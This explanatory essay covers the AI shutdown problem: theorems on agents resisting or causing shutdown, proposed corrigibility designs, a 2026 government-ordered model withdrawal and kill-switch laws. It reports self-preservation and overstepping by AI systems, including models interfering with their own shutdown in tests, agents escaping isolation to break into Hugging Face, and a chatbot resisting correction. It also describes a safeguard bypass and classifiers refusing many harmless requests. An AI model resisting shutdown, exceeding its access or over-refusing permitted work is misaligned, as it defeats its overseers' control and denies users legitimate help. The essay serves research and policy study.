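In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the difficulty goes beyond any particular reward formula. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its job competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the six conditions behind the first theorem:

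1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
4. It doesn't mind probability moving between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
6. It is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, and cares only about what follows.

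Under these conditions, an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. For an agent that prefers the button unpressed, tampering that lowers the chance of a press from 20% to 5% raises the chance of its preferred outcome from 80% to 95%. The agent wants this by condition 3, and by condition 6 the tampering itself doesn't count against it.

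Designers would therefore want an agent with no preference either way. But Thornley also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one, according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down and staying on to earn 10. To be useful, it must prefer earning 11 to earning 10. It must then also prefer staying on to earn 11 over shutting down, so it has a reason to protect itself. Its indifference holds at one exact value and disappears when its prospects improve, as happened with the fixed reward R.

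Patience makes the conflict worse. Benavoli and colleagues report Thornley's observation that an agent who cares about the future may accept a loss now to control the shutdown button later. People want patience in an agent that manages a long project, so patience is another useful quality that works against safe shutdown.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's remedy is to drop the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent prefers five coins to three if both runs last equally long, but it has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, whatever each contains. It still has no preference if the longer run gains a coin, whereas an agent that was indifferent between the two would then prefer the longer one.

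An invented example shows why this could prevent resistance. Blocking the button costs one coin and makes a long run much more likely:

| Choice | Chance of a long run | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10% | 3 | 8 |
| Block the button | 90% | 2 | 7 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because it expects 6.5 coins if it does and 3.5 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Blocking is worse for both short and long runs, so this agent leaves the button alone.

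Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way. Each agent moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. The researchers scored it on two measures, where P(l) is the probability that it ends up with a run of length l:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l ÷ most coins possible in that length)

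Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can be perfectly useful by this definition and still collect far less than it could. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100, an agent that always lengthens the game collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5, yet both have a perfect usefulness score. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he would be better off with the money whether or not he is jailed, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

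Some of this loss is intended, because an agent that valued the other 99 coins would have a reason to resist shutdown. But the agent does not distinguish between staying on against orders and staying on to finish a job. A care robot that ought to keep calling a nurse until someone answers would have no preference for staying on long enough to do so.

The protection also depends on the agent having to give something up to resist shutdown. In the grid, where the agent could sometimes lengthen the game without giving anything up, a perfectly neutral agent did so about half the time. Hudson also objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain, because it compares long runs only with other long runs. It might spend its last moments before shutdown preparing for the one case in a thousand in which the command fails.

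### Ranked values and absolute priority

Another way round the first theorem is to reject condition 6, so that tampering itself counts against an option. Nayebi does this with five separate scores, which in order of importance reward deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the lower scores can make up for a failure to defer.

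If the task score runs from −10 to 10 and the mildest irreversible effect scores −0.5, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for the human scores 1 on deference and bypassing them scores −1, so bypassing loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. The agent waits because bypassing could gain it at most 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 10 = 145 points from truthfulness, caution and the task.

Nayebi proves that such an agent meets four of the five conditions in a single round, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. If the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, the proof only puts an upper limit on the probability of failure. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the total score would put that limit at about 12% for one round. Wider gaps between the weights would lower the limit for the same error.

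In the single-round result, the agent waits for permission every time it can, which is likely to cause alarm fatigue. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, since an agent can obey every stop command and still do harm that nobody stops. The guarantee of benefit holds only if a person switches the agent off whenever its action would do more harm than good on average. If an attacker modifies the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever disobey, although an auditor can check a limited number of steps.

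Benavoli and colleagues argue that no finite weight on obeying is large enough once tasks accumulate. A bonus of 146 for obeying outweighs one task worth 20, but not eight of them, which total 160. Nayebi avoids this in a single round by capping the task score. An infinite bonus doesn't work, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent would score good and bad ways of doing its task equally.

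Their solution is a lexicographic preference. The agent first compares its options on whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and compares them on the task only if they tie, so no number of tasks can outweigh one stop command. Complying means being off after a stop command and staying on otherwise, so the agent has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this ranking into the agent instead of having it learn the ranking from examples of human preferences. If the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a stop, the agent will learn that whichever state was more common is always better.

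Absolute priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. An absolute rule against killing, like Asimov's first law, could stop a robot from even driving to fetch coffee. Benavoli and colleagues consider a stop command much clearer than such a rule. But if testing the button once more makes it even slightly more likely to work, an agent that gives compliance absolute priority should run the test before doing any work, and then run it again. Soares and colleagues had warned of this kind of waste. *Absolutist AI* (2023) adds that a system with duties will be motivated to find loopholes in them, so designers still have to state the duties precisely and train the system to follow them. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement their ranking in a working AI system.

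### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's answer to the grid with the disabling button is to change how the agent scores its plans. It works in three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any stop request at no cost, so that it gains nothing by taking a detour to disable the requests.
2. Score each plan as if the agent were going to refuse, whether or not it will.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

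Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 2, and an agent that goes directly and accepts requests gets shut down half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| Plan | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Disable requests first, refuse any that come | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, accept any that come | 8 | 8.1 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

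The best plan is now the one the designers wanted. The agent receives this score as soon as it selects an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect them. It can still carry out long projects because the score predicts how well the original goal would turn out.

Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance before a request arrives. In a grid experiment, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while agents given standard training, extra rewards for accepting requests, or hard-coded acceptance almost never did.

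An extended version also covers agents that the first agent builds. The penalty for creating an agent that would resist correction is larger than anything the first agent could gain by creating it. But the designers have to know which actions create such agents, and Soares and colleagues distrusted penalties for this reason. The method also doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests unless doing so would leave it at least slightly worse off. It protects only the channels that the designers have approved. In Hudson's experiment, the intended behaviour included disabling a shutdown signal from an unapproved source, so an agent might not cooperate with a bystander who tried to shut it down.

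Another weakness is that the agent has no reason to stay in a position where it can be stopped safely, because it scores every plan as if no stop will succeed. A humanoid robot might carry a heavy load down a staircase even though it would fall if somebody stopped it halfway. Hudson leaves such harms to the original goal, which would need a term to account for them.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

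In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) drops the requirement that an agent should not cause its own shutdown, and proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and its ordinary task secondary. An agent too weak to reach the off-switch does its task, but one capable enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and uses it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024).

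Conitzer places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, with the off-switch between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can but leave the inner one weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can open it. For example, they could set up a public web page that unlocks the inner sandbox when anyone visits it. An agent that gained free access to the internet could then switch itself off at once. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could similarly let an agent able to manipulate its users unlock the inner sandbox.

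A dangerous ability triggers the shutdown here, and the agent has a reason to trigger it rather than avoid it, which is an advantage over ordinary monitoring. The design can still shut down a harmless agent if the puzzle is too easy, or fail to shut down an agent with a dangerous ability that nobody thought of.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never build a dangerous agent, but it relies on four assumptions about every dangerous level of ability:

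- Some lower level is enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test an agent between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That agent presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger agents.

The last assumption seems the least likely to hold. A company whose product keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, especially if it believed the shutdown was a false alarm. Conitzer raises this problem and several others. An agent trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the task. It might build other agents first, to make sure it stayed off. It might also find a way out only after years of service, when people could no longer manage without it. Another danger is that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, which Goldstein and Robinson consider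 less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

### Do the theorems describe the right problem?

Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to shut down can change what an agent prefers, just as a dog that wants to eat something foul off the pavement may still drop it when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and it makes any further tampering disobedient. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to these considerations, so condition 6 would be false for it.

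This is a fair reading of what the theorem proves, but like the off-switch game, it assumes that the agent already cares about people's wishes. Thorstad replies that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue that agents will lack such concern. That is a reasonable rule for debating how large the risk is, but a poor one for designing an off-switch, which people need most when the agent's goal has gone wrong.

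Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who conclude that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad argues that, by this logic, an agent trained not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one, whereas current models generalise much better. His objection is convincing for theft, which is common in training data. It is weaker for shutdown requests if an agent rarely encounters them in training, and Thorstad agrees that more training on such requests could help.

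In tests, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown, though Thorstad considers this weak evidence that an agent would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem covers only agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. This excludes nearly every shutdown that engineers have to design for. For example, it excludes an agent that threatens nobody's survival but blocks its off-switch while deleting a company's records. Thornley's theorem also applies to that agent.

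Thorstad concludes that designers should find out how common resistance to shutdown is before they accept a large loss of performance to prevent it. This counts most against Thornley's remedy, which can give up any amount of value from longer runs. It applies less to the corrigibility transformation, which in theory loses no performance until somebody asks the agent to stop.

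## Who may stop an AI system: the June 2026 withdrawal and the kill-switch laws

Even if an agent obeys every stop command, someone needs the authority to give one and good evidence for doing so. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict access to its two newest models, which Anthropic then withdrew from everyone. The government used export controls because no US law written for AI lets an official halt a running model.

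### How a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same AI system with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block those that might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

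According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, the government told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. The government cited national security but gave no details. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

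Under the order, American customers could have kept both models, but Anthropic cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An operator can limit a stop to certain users only if it can identify them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note for clients, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would make the next order of this kind less disruptive, but people might have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

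### Was it a false alarm?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic replied that this gave nobody a new ability. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the same exploit code. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It added that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone, because no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody gets round.

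Part of the disagreement is about what a breach of a safeguard means. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra zone a safety margin. A bypass that only lets through requests in this margin defeats the classifier without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon finding was a bypass of this kind. An official who hears only that somebody has beaten the safeguards may not be able to distinguish it from a bypass that unlocks everything.

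If Anthropic's account is right, the withdrawal was a false alarm. But nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing business, and the government has disclosed no specific finding. Stopping first was defensible because officials could not immediately know how far the bypass reached, and a withdrawn model can be restored, while a successful attack on a power grid may do permanent damage. That argument gets weaker with every day of testing, though. Anthropic had already reviewed a demonstration of the technique when it announced the shutdown, and the export controls stayed in place for 18 days.

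### The conditions of return

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Miami Herald reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the classifier before the controls were lifted. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for its research. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

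Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because an executive order signed earlier that month had set up a voluntary system for testing new models and stated that it authorised no compulsory licensing. But the export controls worked much like a licence for Fable 5.

No law set these conditions in advance. Perez considers the sequence itself good, because the company fixed the defect, the government checked the repair, and access then returned step by step. A factory robot restarts in a similar way, after somebody has cleared the area and reset the controls. But the factory worker knows the restart procedure beforehand, while Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy the government.

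The company has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. Such a scale would give governments a better basis for a withdrawal than the mere existence of a bypass, but somebody would still have to decide which score justifies one, and the companies drafting the scale have an interest in setting that score high.

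### How often the classifiers stop harmless requests

A classifier can switch off a model for a single request. When Fable 5's classifiers trigger, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that it had deliberately accepted some false alarms.

That figure includes triggers on both harmful and harmless requests. As with automatic brakes, most are probably false alarms because the real danger is rare. If one session in 10,000 were an attack and the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, at most one trigger in 500 would be for a real attack.

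*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a figure closer to the actual false-alarm rate. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general test of AI ability. People running a standard test aren't planning attacks, so nearly all of these handovers must have been false alarms. The article also reports that developers who reached Fable 5 through its programming interface got only a refusal, unless they had arranged for the weaker model to take over.

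Biology had the most false alarms, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these interruptions by about 85% in August, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. The post gives no figure for misses, so it is unclear whether the retrained classifier also misses dangerous requests more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so the safeguard hinders vaccine researchers more than students.

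Another restriction, on requests to help develop rival AI models, affected far fewer people. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first the company did not tell users when the restriction applied, but after complaints it apologised and began telling them. Telling users matters more than the low rate, because people who don't know that a safeguard has stopped them can't report a false alarm.

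The classifier that ended the June shutdown made false alarms more common in ordinary programming work, so some of the disruption continued after the model returned.

### Narrow stops and broad ones

Blocking one request and withdrawing a model from the world are far apart, and there are many options between them. In a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, sort the options by the level at which somebody intervenes. The first two rows below use their examples, and the other two use measures from the June withdrawal and the US bill described later:

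| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or data centre | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the whole data centre |
| Network | Block one internet address for a time | Cut the connections between many addresses |
| Model | Block one kind of request | Stop the model from answering anyone |
| Account | Suspend one user | End access for all users |

They recommend the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Whoever orders the stop therefore has to know where the harm comes from and who controls the right switch, which may be a cloud company or a network operator rather than the AI's developer. In June the government targeted accounts, but the accounts held no record of nationality, so it ended up stopping the model.

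An AI agent is harder to stop because the program that directs it may run on one company's server while the model that does its reasoning runs on another's. Perez points out that if the developer shuts off the model, instructions it has already issued may still go through, and if somebody closes the program, another copy can start elsewhere. Stopping the agent at any level does not recall messages or payments it has already sent.

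In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way to communicate, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents, whatever the law allowed, because nobody knew they were OpenAI's.

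### What European and Asian law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function in high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14(4)(e), the supplier must build the system so that the person overseeing it can use a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" to halt it in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the national authority if it has reason to think the system may be a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

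Perez finds three weaknesses in this arrangement. The Act doesn't define a safe state. No public authority may press the button. And the deployer decides for itself whether the trigger has occurred, although it cannot inspect the model and relies on instructions the supplier wrote. For example, a hospital that noticed a system giving bad advice could suspend it, but this would not stop the system in any other hospital.

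European authorities can make a company correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, normally within 15 working days. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model such as Fable 5 to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to a persistent defect than to an emergency that unfolds in hours.

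South Korea comes closer to an emergency stop. Under a 2020 law on information technology, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user of an AI system to activate an "emergency shutdown" when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request doesn't depend on the company's own judgement, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

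The science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might demand a stop that the company cannot carry out. Because every agency can make that demand, it is also unclear which one would watch for the danger. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system. It does fund research into how to build the shutdown function, which suggests that the function is still largely an idea.

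These laws are unusual. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only the EU's Act, Korea's older law and a Vietnamese law cover systems in operation. Vietnam's law, in force since March, divides the job most completely. Developers and suppliers must act after a serious incident, and state agencies can order a suspension themselves. None of the forty has rules on who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute in July 2026, so it is not on the list of countries with stop powers.

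### The American bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop it. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off a single account or type of use, end all access, stop the model from producing output, and shut the system down.

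The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First the Secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- An AI system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
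- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The trigger's second ground is too slow, because an official who saw a dangerous fault could not use it to issue an order until the fault had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The fourth ground is too loose. It requires no harm at all, so an agent that found a way to cheat at a routine programming task might qualify. The requirement of proportion helps, because the order could be as mild as suspending one account, but it leaves the Secretary a great deal of discretion.

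The Secretary also could not have used the bill to order the June withdrawal, because none of its four grounds covers researchers bypassing a safeguard. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion either, because that began in a test. A court would have to decide whether agents that have escaped from a test are still being tested.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would be ruinous for a company at the bill's revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, but a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in nearly seven times that fine every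 day.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance. These requirements are sensible, but the bill has no rules for restarting a system. An order would have no expiry date and would not need to set conditions for lifting it.

In early October, Perez listed the bill as referred to a House subcommittee, with Moran as its only cosponsor. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described AI kill switches as a proposal by policymakers and linked to further bills in both houses of Congress.

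They also linked to an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September to "advance the creation" of an AI kill switch. That wording describes a plan to develop a switch, which officials cannot yet use. Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and all the versions of it they controlled. A California law now requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents, but it does not let the office that receives the reports stop the model. The state's closest equivalent to an off-switch is a labelling rule. It requires a supplier to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated.

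### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Perez's analysis of past incidents gives some idea of what stopped AI systems before there were laws for stopping them. Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and had two language models from rival companies, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each one independently under fixed instructions. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

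In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government or agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical switch acted in real time | 32 |

The mechanism most people picture when they hear "kill switch" was the rarest. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began producing racist posts. In 2019, US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

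Perez then asked what was missing when nobody stopped the system. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, somebody could have created one but had not. Of these, 506 lacked the authority to require a stop and 126 lacked the technology. Technology was the more common gap in cases of physical harm and cases where agents acted with little supervision, with authority the missing element in only 20% and 14% respectively. A law that only grants authority would therefore do least for robots and agents, because it would authorise stops that nobody has the technology to carry out.

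The overall split between authority and technology depends largely on one classification choice. Perez instructed both models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a gap in the law, and Claude cited this instruction in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 were classified as gaps in technology instead, the share due to missing authority would fall from 80% to 28%. If only the 249 cases in which both models cited the instruction were reclassified, it would fall to 41%. Perez tests the result only by reversing the 78 cases in which the instruction settled a disagreement between the models, which leaves the share at 68% or more. There is good reason to treat deepfakes as a legal problem, since a court can order a website to remove one.

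It is also unclear what counts as a "stop". Perez counts Uber's suspension of its road tests after the death in Tempe. Perez does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a small child, because the harm was already over, although that was also true in Tempe. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

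The database contains mainly things that went wrong. A switch that works well may prevent an incident and leave little to report, so the figure of 32 is weak evidence of how well built-in switches perform. The data are more useful for showing how rarely AI systems have resisted a stop. Perez found two cases: xAI's chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept bringing up a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it, and the Cruise taxi that drove away from police in San Francisco, supposedly to stop somewhere safer.

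### The case for a kill-switch law

Governments will stop AI systems whether or not they have a law for it. In June 2026 the US government did so under an unpublished directive, with no stated reasons, time limit or conditions for return. A statute could require all three. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

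A law can also make companies prepare. Nobody can build a way to suspend one group of users, or find out which server an agent is running on, in the 90 minutes after an order arrives. Perez's figures on physical harm and agents also support requiring this preparation. For these systems, a duty to build and maintain a way to stop them is more useful than giving another official the power to order a stop.

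### The case against

A broad stop hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. If hospitals or banks come to depend on such a model, withdrawing it could be as dangerous as cutting the power to a chemical plant's cooling pumps. The American bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but its provision for emergency orders doesn't mention that risk. Perez would add a duty on essential services to maintain a minimum level of service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or approving payments.

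An administration could also abuse the power by using it against a company it disliked, or by threatening to use it to win other concessions. The June order applied to one company although, according to Anthropic's evidence, models from its competitors could do the same things. Under the bill, the Secretary who issues an order would also be the first to hear the appeal, and the information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A criminal who impersonated an official could shut down a competitor or a hospital's software, so companies would have to verify every order before obeying it, which would slow their response.

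The hardest objection to answer is that other copies and other models keep running. Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, and an American order to Anthropic did not affect it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anybody with suitable computers can run a copy. The bill would not cover a group that ran a copy privately, because it applies only to large companies that sell access. It requires the Secretary to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but changing the definitions would not remove copies already on thousands of private machines. Orders to chip owners or data centres could stop some of these copies, though Perez found no law in force that provides for such orders.

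This is a good reason not to rely on a kill switch alone, but a weak reason to have none. A stop would matter most for the most capable models, which run mostly on servers that a few companies control. The dangers of overreach are more serious, and they depend on how a legislature writes the law. Perez would require each emergency order to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, state who can certify that the system is fit to return, and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. Under a seven-day limit, for example, the US government would have had to justify the June withdrawal twice more before it lifted the controls.
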